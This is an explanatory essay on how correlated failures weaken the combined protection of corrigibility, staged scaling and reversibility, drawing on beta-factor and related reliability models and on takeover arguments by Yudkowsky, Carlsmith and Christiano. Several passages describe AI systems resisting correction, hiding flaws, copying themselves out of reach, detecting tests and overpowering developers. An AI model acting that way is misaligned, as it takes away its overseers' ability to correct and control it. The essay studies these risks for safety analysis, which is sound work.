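# How correlated failure reduces the combined protection of AI correction strategies

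## What are the three correction strategies, and how should their protection combine?

In AI safety, a correction strategy is a way of noticing and repairing a mistake with an AI system before the mistake becomes permanent. Three strategies recur in discussions of advanced AI. Corrigibility means that a system accepts correction, changes and shutdown from the people responsible for it. Staged scaling means raising a system's capability or reach in steps, with a check that can halt the next step. Reversibility means being able to withdraw a deployed system and undo what it has done.

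A developer that uses all three correction strategies should be safer than a developer that uses one. How much safer depends on whether the strategies fail on the same occasions or on different ones, and the difference can be a factor of a hundred or more. Reliability engineers face the same problem with backup pumps and duplicate alarms, and their calculations apply to AI with little change.

### Why there may be only one attempt

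Engineers usually learn from failures, such as a cracked bridge, and build the next one better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that people can learn this way from sufficiently capable AI. The standard statement of his worry is MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of obstacles to surviving artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), which he published in June 2022. It describes a "first critical try", the first time people run an AI capable enough that it would kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. People can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but a large enough error at the dangerous level would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky expects that researchers with a hundred years and unlimited retries would find out which ideas work,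 and he attributes most of the danger to the lack of retries.

The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's early writing. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, reproduces his "default scenario", in which the first self-modifying AI to surpass humans potentially has almost absolute physical power over the world. He and Nate Soares are concerned with hypothetical systems "smarter than humanity collectively", as a Lawfare article on their 2025 book put it, rather than with present ones.

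Yudkowsky argues in the 2022 MIRI list that tests on weaker systems would not settle the matter in advance, because some problems may first appear only at high capability. One of his examples is an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look better aligned than it is, where "aligned" means pursuing the goals its developers intended. If this problem appears about as early as the average alignment problem, around half of all alignment problems will first arise in systems that can already hide them. Another example is overpowering the developers, which an AI can seriously consider only once it expects to succeed.

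Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), defines a first critical try more exactly by tying it to a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to kill or disempower all humans if the AI tries. Once an AI has that ability, safety can no longer rest on what AI systems are unable to do and depends instead on what they choose to do. Carlsmith thinks it isn't obvious that any single AI must ever reach this point, and he urges people to keep power spread widely enough that none does. He finds it harder to rule out a group of AIs that could take over by coordinating, or a set of AIs that all seek power at around the same time without coordinating. He also notes that a critical try need not be alarming in itself. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a first critical try with respect to poison, and people do it daily because the chance of poison is tiny.

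The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something before it. He expects researchers to study deception, for instance, in systems too weak to do much harm with it, and he thinks AI capability rises gradually during training. His own worry is more about institutions. He thinks companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it.

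Yudkowsky (2026) replied in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that the issue is whether people learn enough. NASA had earlier probes, vacuum chambers and exact physical laws to draw on, and still lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. One commenter on the essay said the remaining disagreement is about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones, and doubted that the essay's arguments could determine the amount. That seems fair, since the space probes are good evidence that careful preparation can fall short, but not of how far short it would fall with AI.

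### What each strategy must do, and what counts as failure

The three strategies make up for the lack of a second try in different ways. Staged scaling adds lower-stakes attempts before the dangerous one. Corrigibility and reversibility make it possible to repair a mistake in that attempt afterward.

Corrigibility matters when an AI system has a flaw and its overseers try to retrain, restrict or stop it. The strategy succeeds if the system lets them, and fails if the system prevents the correction from taking hold by resisting, concealing the flaw, or copying itself out of reach. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect such failures. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal, so a capable, goal-directed system will treat shutdown and modification as obstacles, even without a survival instinct. Yudkowsky also reports that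 MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow shutdown without actively seeking it. Christiano regards that as weak evidence, since MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

Staged scaling checks a system before each step up in capability or reach, so that the developer can stop if the check reveals a flaw. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI says it wants to learn continuously by deploying less powerful versions, so as to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It also calls for public standards on when to stop a training run, when to judge a model safe to release and when to pull one from use. Staged scaling fails if the flaw does not show at the level tested, or if it shows and the developer carries on. A check at one step is informative about the next only if the two resemble each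 other, so it matters that OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, has come to see the approach to AGI as a continuous process. Yudkowsky thinks continuity is not much comfort, since the Mars Observer probe also travelled continuously and was still lost. As MIRI points out, a cautious project that halts does nothing to stop an incautious one, so one developer's check offers no protection against a disaster that another developer causes.

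Reversibility matters once a flawed system has been deployed. People must discover the flaw in time, take every copy out of service and repair the damage. This can fail because some copies are out of reach, the harm cannot be undone, or withdrawal costs so much that nobody orders it. MIRI expects the cost of withdrawal to rise as AI becomes entangled with the global economy.

In practice the strategies overlap. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes catching and fixing misalignment through safeguards that let developers change course after they have built or deployed a misaligned model. This plan uses both corrigibility and reversibility, and another author could reasonably draw the line between them elsewhere.

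Correction mechanisms can break. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that a correction mechanism can counter a one-shot problem without removing it, just as wings hold up an aeroplane that still has weight. He likewise treats France's forts, army reforms and invasion plans before 1940 as one attempt. However many of the three strategies a developer uses, they face the first critical case together, so the number that matters is the chance that all of them fail in that case.

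### Failure on demand and the product rule

In engineering, a "demand" is an occasion when a protection needs to work, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails on such an occasion. A smoke alarm that stays silent in 100 out of 1,000 fires has a probability of failure on demand of 10%. For a correction strategy, a demand is a mistake with an AI system that will become a permanent disaster unless something stops it. The probability of failure on demand doesn't measure how often such mistakes arise.

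A layer is any one protection in a set of which a single success is enough to prevent the accident. With three layers, disaster requires all three to fail on the same demand. Let C, S and R stand for the failures of corrigibility, staged scaling and reversibility on a given demand. The failures are independent if news of one leaves the chances of the others unchanged: P(S given C) = P(S), and P(R given C and S) = P(R). In that case, and not in general, the probabilities multiply:

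P(C and S and R) = P(C) × P(S) × P(R)

Multiplying the three failure rates to get the chance that all three strategies fail requires more than independence between each pair. If each strategy fails 10% of the time and every pair is independent, any two fail together on 1% of demands, but the third may fail on all of those demands or on none. The chance that all three fail can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 1%, while the product rule gives 0.1%.

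Suppose corrigibility, staged scaling and reversibility each fail on 100 of 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, staged scaling fails on 10 of the 100 demands where corrigibility failed, and reversibility fails on 1 of those 10. If the strategies always fail together, all three fail on the same 100 demands, so the second and third add no protection. A fourth or even a tenth strategy that failed on the same demands would add none either.

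| Pattern of failures | Demands, out of 1,000, on which all three fail | Chance of disaster per demand |
|---|---|---|
| No two strategies fail on the same demand | 0 | 0% |
| Independent failures | 1 | 0.1% |
| All three always fail together | 100 | 10% |

The chance of disaster can never exceed the failure probability of the best single strategy, here 10%. The most interesting cases fall between 0.1% and 10%, and engineers often describe a position in that range by the beta factor, the fraction of a layer's failures whose cause makes all the layers fail together. The chance can also fall below 0.1% if one strategy's failure makes another's success more likely. For example, an AI that openly fights its overseers defeats corrigibility but may reveal itself at the next staged check.

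The gap between the two figures widens when demands recur. Carlsmith notes that more critical tries may follow the first as developers build more powerful systems. Over twenty demands, if the outcomes are independent, a 0.1% chance of disaster per demand gives about a 2% chance of at least one disaster, and a 10% chance per demand gives about 88%.

### When multiplication applies at all

All of this assumes that any one strategy, working alone, would prevent the disaster. If instead all three had to work, each extra strategy would add another way to fail. If each strategy independently has a 10% chance of failing, the combined protection fails 0.1% of the time when one success is enough, 2.8% when two of the three must work, and 27.1% (1 − 0.9³) when all three must.

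These strategies may not meet the condition, even if they appear to. A corrigible system helps nobody if its overseers never notice a problem, and even a perfect withdrawal procedure is useless if the system can block it. If a staged check found the flaw, the system then accepted shutdown and the developer cleaned up the damage, those would be three steps of one strategy.

A stricter definition avoids the problem. Each strategy counts as successful only if it would have averted the disaster without the other two, so corrigibility has to include noticing that correction is needed, and reversibility has to work even against a system that resists. Any one success is then enough by definition. But this definition raises each strategy's failure rate and makes the failures harder to treat as independent, because one missed warning can now make all three fail.

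The 10% is illustrative. Nobody has measured how often any of these strategies fails when people need it, and the situations that matter most can't be tested safely. Carlsmith adds that people will not necessarily know when a first critical try is happening. Some would say 10% is far too low. Yudkowsky's 2022 MIRI list calls corrigibility "lethally unworkable". The choice of figure affects how much dependence matters. If each strategy has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million if their failures are independent and one in a hundred if they always fail together. If each has a 90% chance of failing, those figures become 73% and 90%. Overlap between failures therefore matters little to a reader who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about all three strategies, but for someone who thinks each is fairly reliable, it could account for most of the remaining risk.

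## How much protection is lost when failures share a cause?

In the running example, the chance of disaster rises with the beta factor, β, from 0.1% when failures are independent (β = 0) to 10% when they always coincide (β = 100%).

### Splitting each failure probability in two

The beta-factor model divides a layer's failure probability p into a shared part, βp, and a separate part, (1 − β)p. The shared part covers causes that defeat every layer at once, which engineers call common-cause failures. The separate part covers causes that defeat one layer and leave the others alone, and the model treats these as independent from layer to layer. So there are two ways for three layers to fail together. Either a shared cause occurs, or each layer happens to fail for its own reasons on the same demand. Adding the two probabilities gives

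P(all three fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

In the running example, each strategy fails on 100 of 1,000 demands. If β = 10%, 10 of these failures have a shared cause that defeats all three strategies. Each strategy's other 90 failures are independent, so all three coincide on about 0.7 demands (1,000 × 0.09³). Disaster therefore follows on about 11 demands, compared with 1 under the product rule.

| β | Chance that all three fail, p = 10% | Multiple of the independent figure | Chance that all three fail, p = 1% | Multiple of the independent figure |
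|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.20% | 2 | 0.010% | about 100 |
| 5% | 0.59% | 6 | 0.050% | about 500 |
| 10% | 1.07% | 11 | 0.10% | about 1,000 |
| 20% | 2.05% | 21 | 0.20% | about 2,000 |

A β of 1% doubles the risk at p = 10%, because the risk from shared causes (0.1%) then equals the total risk if failures were independent.

The formula is an approximation because it ignores demands on which a shared cause and a separate one both occur. The error is small when failures are rare but large if each strategy is assumed to fail 90% of the time. With β = 10%, the formula then gives a 62% chance that all of them fail, which can't be right because it is below the 73% for independent failures. An exact calculation gives slightly more than 73%.

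Fleming introduced the model at the nuclear reactor company General Atomics in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause Failures* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) reports that he took β from operating experience, as the fraction of unit failures that were common to several units. The review found 20 models that descend from his or resemble it. Engineers usually apply the split to a failure rate per hour, but the arithmetic is much the same for failures per demand.

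### What extra layers and better layers can buy

The shared part βp does not depend on the number of layers, so under this model adding layers cannot bring the combined failure rate below βp. With p and β both at 10%, that limit is 1%. Two layers fail together on 1.81% of demands, three on 1.07% and four on 1.01%.

Zio's (2025) lecture slides on dependent failures give an extreme example. A designer wants a system that fails less than once in ten billion demands, using components that each fail 20% of the time. Fifteen in parallel would be enough if they failed independently, since 0.2¹⁵ is about 0.3 in ten billion. But if all fifteen share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 demands, the system fails about 300,000 times as often. With eight or more components, the power supply accounts for most of the risk.

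A shared cause multiplies the combined risk by more when the individual layers are better. Dividing the formula by p³ shows that the combined risk is about β/p² + (1 − β)³ times what it would be if the layers failed independently. At β = 10%, this factor is 11 for layers that fail 10% of the time and about 1,000 for layers that fail 1% of the time. Improving each layer's failure rate from 10% to 1% still cuts the combined risk tenfold, from 1.07% to 0.10%, but the same improvement in independent layers would cut it a thousandfold.

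A good deal of protection survives. At β = 10%, three strategies together fail on 1.07% of demands, which is nine times better than one strategy alone. Adding layers can improve on a single layer by at most a factor of 1/β, which is tenfold at β = 10% and fivefold at β = 20%. Whether a ninefold gain is enough depends on how often demands arise. Over twenty demands, a 1.07% chance of disaster each time adds up to about 19%, compared with 2% if the strategies failed independently and 88% if they always failed together.

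Under the formula, with three strategies and p and β both at 10%, halving each strategy's failure probability lowers the combined failure probability to 0.51%, and halving β lowers it to 0.59%. Adding three more strategies of the same quality, subject to the same shared causes, lowers it only to 1.00%.

These comparisons hold β fixed while p changes, and that may be wrong. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, points out that techniques that make single components more reliable may not remove shared faults at the same rate as separate ones. Suppose a developer cuts the separate part of each strategy's failures from 9% to 1% but leaves the shared 1% untouched. Each strategy then fails one-fifth as often, but β rises from 10% to 50% and the combined risk falls only from 1.07% to 1.00%. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether β stays constant. The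 question matters for AI because most safety work improves one strategy at a time.

### Coupling factors

One cause can defeat several layers only if something connects them. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, distinguishes the root cause (the basic fault, whose correction would prevent similar failures) from the coupling factor, a property the layers share that exposes them all to the same cause. Examples of coupling factors include the same design, software, installation staff, maintenance staff, procedures, environment and physical location.

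The same fault can be harmless or disastrous depending on the coupling. The International Atomic Energy Agency's manual *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) gives the example of a pump that stops because moisture got into its control cabinet. A maintenance crew had failed to seal the cabinet, and a steam leak then made the room humid. A second pump fails with it only if its cabinet is also unsealed and it stands in the same damp conditions. The manual also notes that a mistake in a written maintenance procedure affects every crew that follows it, whenever they do the work, whereas a slip by one crew is unlikely to disable several pumps unless that crew services them all within a short time.

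Coupling also weakens with distance. *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff report, reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021. Only 10 affected similar components in more than one reactor at the same site, and 6 of those involved strainers, which filter cooling water drawn from outside the plant. Debris or ice in the water can reach every reactor on the site, so separation between reactors protects strainers less. Until it has better data, the NRC recommends multiplying the usual common-cause parameters by 0.1 for failures that span two reactors. It warns that the review was preliminary and could have missed some events.

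In the model, removing a root cause reduces the failure probability p, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that this works against dependent and independent failures alike. Separating the layers, or making them different, reduces β. Coupling factors could also link the three correction strategies. For example, one team might write the criteria for the staged checks, the shutdown procedure and the withdrawal plan, and all three strategies might depend on the same tests to reveal a flaw. An error in a test would then affect everyone who relied on it, as the faulty written procedure did in the IAEA example.

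When engineers can identify a specific shared cause of failure, such as a power supply, they add it to the system model as a separate event and use β only for the shared causes they couldn't list. The IAEA manual recommends this wherever it is practical. Likewise, an analyst who knows that all three correction strategies depend on one test should model that test directly and use β for the remaining shared causes.

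### Typical values of the beta factor

Much of industry knows the beta factor from IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems. One of its annexes gives assessors 37 yes-or-no questions, 20 about physical design and the rest about analysis, human factors and the environment. The answers are scored, and the total determines β, which falls between 0.5% and 5% for the units that decide whether to act, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry out the action. In the running example, a β of 0.5% gives a combined failure probability of 0.15%, and a β of 10% gives 1.07%.

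Rausand and Lundteigen report criticisms that even designers find some of this checklist's questions ambiguous, that nobody has explained the scores, and that improving on one or a few questions may leave β unchanged. An older checklist, from Humphreys in 1987, gives a β of 30% to a system with the worst marks on everything and 0.1% to one with the best. It gives the most weight to operating procedures, ahead of physical separation. That seems relevant to AI, where much of the protection consists of people following procedures, although the weights come from expert judgement.

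Some data come from nuclear plants. The IAEA manual suggests a generic β of 10% as a cautious choice for components with little or no record, and states that common-cause failure probabilities are typically at most about 20% of single-component ones. Littlewood cites a 1981 study by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, who claimed to have some data for β values between 7% and 40%. For three strategies that each fail with probability p = 10%, that range gives a combined failure probability between 0.8% and 4.0%. The same study also considered a system that needs two of its three components to function. To keep the system's failure probability below 0.1%, each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only 0.5% of the time with realistic allowance for common causes.

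### When a shared cause defeats only some layers

Of the 341 events in the NRC review, 74 disabled every component in the group. The other 267 disabled only some components, or left at least one degraded rather than clearly failed. Fleming's beta-factor model, by contrast, assumes that a shared cause always disables every layer. Govardhan Rao and colleagues also found the model too pessimistic for larger groups, although it predicts reliability well for pairs of components.

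The multiple-Greek-letter model, from 1983, adds a parameter for each extra level of sharing. With three layers, β becomes the chance that the cause of one layer's failure also makes at least one other layer fail. A second parameter, γ (gamma), is the chance that a cause shared by at least two layers makes all three fail. If γ is 100%, the model is the same as Fleming's.

If p and β are 10% as before and γ is 50%, each strategy fails 9% of the time on its own, 0.25% of the time through causes it shares with each one of the other two alone, and 0.5% of the time through causes it shares with both. All three can fail through one shared cause (0.5%), through three separate failures (0.07%), or through a cause that defeats two strategies while the third fails on its own (another 0.07%). The total is 0.64%, compared with 1.07% when every shared cause defeats all three. With γ at 0, no single cause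 defeats all three, but the total is still 0.22%, about twice the figure for independent failures.

The alpha-factor model, which Mosleh and Siu proposed in 1987, describes the same situation in terms that are easier to count. The factor α₂, for example, is the share of all failure events in which exactly two layers fail. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of events in which one, two and three layers fail, then

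αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

In the example with γ = 50%, 1,000 demands would produce on average 270 single failures, 7.5 double failures and 5 triple failures. The alpha factors are each kind's share of the total, or 0.9558, 0.0265 and 0.0177. An analyst can estimate these shares from counts of each kind of failure, without knowing how many demands produced them. This is useful in nuclear plants, where, as the IAEA manual notes, engineers often have good figures for single failures but must borrow common-cause data from elsewhere. The IAEA recommended the alpha-factor model for this reason. *Analytical Background and Techniques* (1989), by Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, supplied the theory behind the IAEA's procedures.

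Alpha factors are fractions of failure events, while a beta factor is the fraction of one component's failures that are shared. In the same example, only about 4.4% of failure events are shared, but 10% of each strategy's failures are, because a shared event counts as a failure for two or three strategies. The NRC's current alpha factors for a group of four emergency diesel generators that fail while running are 0.987, 0.00706, 0.00455 and 0.00154 for events involving one, two, three and four generators. All four fail together in about 0.15% of failure events, and about 3% of individual generator failures occur in shared events. That 3% is well below the IAEA's generic 10%, though it comes from one type of equipment under strict inspection.

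In models that allow partial failures, the floor also falls as layers are added. PDS, a Norwegian method that uses a similar generalisation of β, multiplies the shared part βp by 0.5 for three layers, 0.3 for four, 0.2 for five and 0.15 for six, when one working layer is enough. With p and β at 10%, the shared part falls from 0.5% with three layers to 0.15% with six. The three extra layers therefore cut the shared part by a factor of about three, whereas they would cut the chance of all layers failing by a factor of 1,000 if failures were independent. The multipliers are based on expert judgement about how often a third layer fails once two have failed, which PDS puts at 50%.

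A shared cause can account for most of the risk of total failure even if it rarely disables every component. In the binomial failure rate model, which Vesely introduced in 1977, shocks arrive at random and each component then fails with some fixed probability. Rausand and Lundteigen give an example with three identical components, tested once a year, where the system works as long as one of them does. Each component fails on its own at a rate of 5 per million hours. Shocks arrive at a rate of 10 per million hours, and each component has a 20% chance of failing in a shock. Only 0.8% of shocks disable all three components, but shocks account for about 94% of the chance that the system is down when needed.

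### Why correlation between pairs is not enough

Failures of two layers together are more common than failures of three, so it is tempting to measure the overlap between each pair and work out the rest. The usual measure is the phi correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no failure records. It is 0 under independence and at most 1. In the beta-factor example with p and β at 10%, any two strategies fail together on 1.81% of demands, compared with 1% under independence, so

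phi = (0.0181 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09

That sounds like a weak correlation, and it doesn't determine how often all three strategies fail together. If every pair fails together on 1.81% of demands, all three could fail together on between 0% and 1.81% of them.

Another reasonable model gives a different answer within that range. Littlewood describes a 1987 model by Hughes in which a component's failure probability varies with its operating conditions. If one of two similar pumps fails, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. Under any given set of conditions, the failures are independent. The analyst must choose how the failure probability varies. One convenient choice is a smooth family of curves called beta distributions, which gives the beta-binomial model and is unrelated to the beta factor.

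If the failure probability varies in this way around an average of 10%, with enough spread to produce the same phi correlation of 0.09, any two strategies again fail together on 1.81% of demands. But all three fail together on only 0.45%, less than half of the 1.07% under the beta factor model. The pair correlation alone therefore does not determine how often all three fail.

In both models, if one strategy has failed, the chance that a second has also failed is 18%. But if two have failed, the chance that the third has also failed is 59% in the beta-factor model and 25% in the beta-binomial model. In the beta-factor model, conditions are in effect ordinary on 99% of demands, and every strategy fails on the remaining 1%, so two failures are strong evidence that the demand is one of that 1%. In the beta-binomial model, conditions range gradually from easy to hard, and two failures mostly indicate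 fairly hard conditions. Adding a strategy therefore helps more in the beta-binomial model, where a fourth reduces the chance of total failure from 0.45% to 0.14%. In the beta-factor model, a fourth reduces it only from 1.07% to 1.01%.

Choosing between these models for the correction strategies requires a judgement about what the shared causes are like. An AI that could overpower its developers would defeat every strategy at once, so the beta factor seems to describe that danger better. A rushed schedule that leads developers to apply each strategy somewhat less carefully seems to fit the beta-binomial better. Both kinds of cause may be present together.

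The IAEA manual reports that two benchmark exercises, one European and one Scandinavian, found that the choice of model is not important if the analysts use a consistent set of data. This agrees with the calculation above when the data include triple failures, because two models fitted to the same record of single, double and triple failures have to reproduce all three. The models disagree when the data lack triple failures and these have to be estimated from the model, as is the case with AI.

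### Which assumptions fail for AI

These models were built for groups of similar parts. Under the symmetry assumption in the IAEA manual, the chance that a given set of components fails depends on how many there are, not on which ones. According to the NRC report, current models also assume that all components in a group are equally reliable. Corrigibility, staged scaling and reversibility are not interchangeable in this way, because corrigibility is largely a property of the AI system, while staged scaling and reversibility depend on what people do.

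Engineers sometimes handle unequal components by using the geometric mean of their failure rates. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the result can be unrealistic when the rates are far apart. If three strategies fail 0.1%, 10% and 50% of the time, the geometric mean is 3.7%, and a β of 10% gives a shared failure rate of 0.37%. That is impossible, because all three can't fail together more often than the best one fails, which is 0.1% of the time.

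The more common practice, according to the IAEA manual, is to treat fully diverse components as not susceptible to common-cause failure, though the manual advises care where they contain identical parts. A case in the NRC report is evidence against setting β to zero for the correction strategies on this basis. In 1998, the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven emergency feedwater pumps at one plant. The designers had given the pumps different drivers so that they would not fail together, but the pumps shared a type of part. The NRC still recommends leaving such links out of the standard models because the data are so thin, and acknowledges that this may underestimate the risk.

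Predicting future failures from past ones also assumes that the equipment and its surroundings stay broadly the same. Even in nuclear plants, β depends heavily on circumstances. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, give an average α₂ of 0.0205 for pairs of components across all causes, and 0.219 for failures caused by extreme environmental stress. This means that about 4% of each component's failures are shared on average, and about 36% under extreme stress. They argue that engineers should model such events as consequences of the storm or debris that caused them, instead of averaging them into a general parameter. AI systems change far more between generations than a diesel generator does in its working life, and a more capable system changes the conditions that the correction strategies face.

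Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, observe that common-mode failures in hardware are often spread out over time, which has helped existing systems cope with them. Identical software in identical redundant systems, however, can fail everywhere at the same moment, and copies of one AI model are identical software. Engineers who find one corroded pump can inspect the others before they fail, but there may be no such opportunity when every copy of a model responds in the same way to the same input.

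Finally, the models need failure data, which is becoming scarce even in the nuclear industry. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that common-cause events at US plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Complete failures of a whole group fell from 5 a year to one every two years. The decline is good for safety but makes the parameters harder to estimate, and Ma and colleagues think a new method may be necessary. Splitting the record by cause leaves even less data for each estimate. In the dataset that Wishart and colleagues examined, about a quarter of the entries had an error factor above 20, meaning roughly that the plausible upper value was more than 20 times the middle one. They consider such entries effectively undetermined.

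The correction strategies have no comparable record. Methods exist for drawing cautious conclusions from very few failures, but for now the strategies' β has to come mainly from judgement. The chance that all three fail is 0.59% if β is 5% and 2.05% if β is 20%, and there are no failure data yet to show which is closer.

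## How is the chance that all three fail worked out step by step?

Without failure data, an analyst can still split the chance that all three strategies fail into smaller questions and estimate the answer to each. The chain rule of probability supplies the questions. With C, S and R again standing for the failures of corrigibility, staged scaling and reversibility on a given demand,

P(C and S and R) = P(C) × P(S given C) × P(R given C and S)

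The chance that all three fail is the chance that corrigibility fails, times the chance that staged scaling fails on demands where corrigibility has failed, times the chance that reversibility fails on demands where the other two have failed.

### Why the rule is exact

Suppose corrigibility fails on 100 of 1,000 demands, staged scaling also fails on 50 of those 100, and reversibility also fails on 34 of those 50. All three then fail on 34 of the 1,000 demands, or 3.4%. Multiplying the fractions 100/1,000 × 50/100 × 34/50 gives the same answer because the 100s and the 50s cancel. These counts cancel whatever their values, so the rule holds whether the strategies fail independently, always fail together, or fall somewhere in between.

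The product rule is the special case for independent failures. The models of shared failure from reliability engineering are also chains, each with its own conditional terms. Here are four patterns in which every strategy fails 10% of the time:

| Pattern of failures | Corrigibility fails | Staging fails, given that | Reversal fails, given both | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.10% |
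| Beta-binomial model, phi = 0.09 | 10% | 18% | 25% | 0.45% |
| Beta-factor model, β = 10% | 10% | 18% | 59% | 1.07% |
| Always together | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The hundredfold difference comes entirely from the conditional terms. Knowing exactly how often each strategy fails, and nothing else, would provide only one of the three numbers that the chain needs.

The chain can start with any strategy, and every order must give the same answer, so analysts can check whether their judgements are consistent. Suppose an analyst thinks corrigibility fails on 10% of demands, staged scaling fails on 20%, and staged scaling fails on half the demands where corrigibility fails. Both then fail on 5% of demands, so the analyst must also believe that corrigibility fails on a quarter of the demands where staged scaling fails. If that seems wrong, at least one of the other numbers is wrong too. The overall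 rates also limit the conditional ones. If staged scaling fails on only 2% of demands, it can't fail on more than 20% of the demands where corrigibility fails, even if all its failures fall there.

### What each term asks

The corrigibility term, P(C), asks how often overseers fail to notice and correct a dangerous flaw.

The staging term, P(S given C), is the probability that the staged checks miss a system that already resists correction, or that the developer carries on despite a warning. It can differ from the checks' overall failure rate because the systems that resist correction are not a typical sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 corrigibility failures involve systems that conceal their flaw and 40 involve systems that openly refuse correction. If the checks miss 80% of the concealing systems and 5% of the openly resistant ones, they miss 48 + 2 = 50 of the 100,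 so the staging term is 50%. The same checks could have an overall failure rate of only 10% if they missed 5.6% of the dangerous systems that accept correction.

The words "given C" mean that C has happened, whether or not the developer knows it. When a system openly refuses correction, the developer has a warning before the next check that a concealed flaw would not give, so the example assumes a miss rate of only 5% for systems that openly refuse.

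The reversal term, P(R given C and S), is the chance that reversal fails for the systems that remain. In the example, 48 of the 50 remaining systems conceal their flaw, so the term depends almost entirely on how likely people are to discover, withdraw and clean up after a system that hides its flaw well enough to defeat both its overseers and the checks. Such a system is probably also in wide use by then, because it passed the checks. Experience of withdrawing ordinary software is of little help in estimating this chance.

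### A shared flaw that nobody has noticed

A shared cause can raise the conditional terms even if no strategy's failure affects another strategy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI system has a hidden flaw that weakens all three strategies, such as an ability to tell when people are testing it. Each strategy fails 70% of the time if the system has the flaw and about 3.3% of the time if it doesn't. In either case, the three failures are independent of one another. Each strategy's overall failure rate is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.033, or about 10%, as in the running example.

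Take 1,000 such worlds, with one demand in each:

| | Worlds with the flaw (100) | Worlds without it (900) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility fails | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Staged scaling fails as well | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Reversibility fails as well | 34.3 | 0.03 | 34.3 |

The chain is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.69, or about 3.4%, which is 34 times the figure for independent failures.

The terms rise because each failure makes it more likely that the developer is in a world with the flaw. Before any failure, the chance of the flaw is 10%. Once corrigibility has failed, it is 70%, since 70 of the 100 such cases come from worlds with the flaw. The staging term is therefore 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.033, or 50%. Once staged scaling has failed too, the chance of the flaw is 98%, and the reversal term is 69%, close to the 70% failure rate in a world known to have the flaw.

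A hidden flaw may persist from one demand to the next, because developers build new systems with the methods they used for the old ones. If each of twenty demands had its own separate 10% chance of the flaw, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 50%. If there is instead a single 10% chance that the flaw is present on all twenty, and it is otherwise absent from all of them, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. A disaster is almost certain with the flaw and has a less than 0.1% chance without it. Most developers in this second case would see every demand pass safely, and some would conclude that their protection was far better than 10% failure rates suggest.

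*Probing the Improbable*, a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes, uses the same two-state arithmetic to judge safety arguments. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) splits the chance of a disaster X according to whether the argument that it won't happen, A, is sound:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The total can never be less than its second part, however low the risk is when the safety argument is sound. The paper applies this to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second part must be below about 1.5 in ten billion to keep the expected number of deaths below one. If the safety argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. In the example of the correction strategies, the worlds with the flaw contribute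 0.10 × 0.70³, or 3.43%, to the combined risk. If the strategies never failed in the other worlds, each strategy's overall failure rate would drop from 10% to 7%, but the combined risk would still be 3.43%.

### How the answer moves with the flaw

The chance that all three fail depends on how likely the flaw is and how much it weakens the strategies. The table below shows this chance. Each strategy's overall failure rate is held at 10% by adjusting its failure rate when the flaw is absent.

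| Chance of the flaw | Each strategy fails 30% of the time if the flaw is present | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.21% | 0.43% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 0.20% | 0.67% | 1.75% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 0.31% | 1.27% | 3.43% | 10% |

The top right figure is the same as the beta-factor model's at β = 10%. Ordinary experience would seldom reveal rare flaws of this extreme kind.

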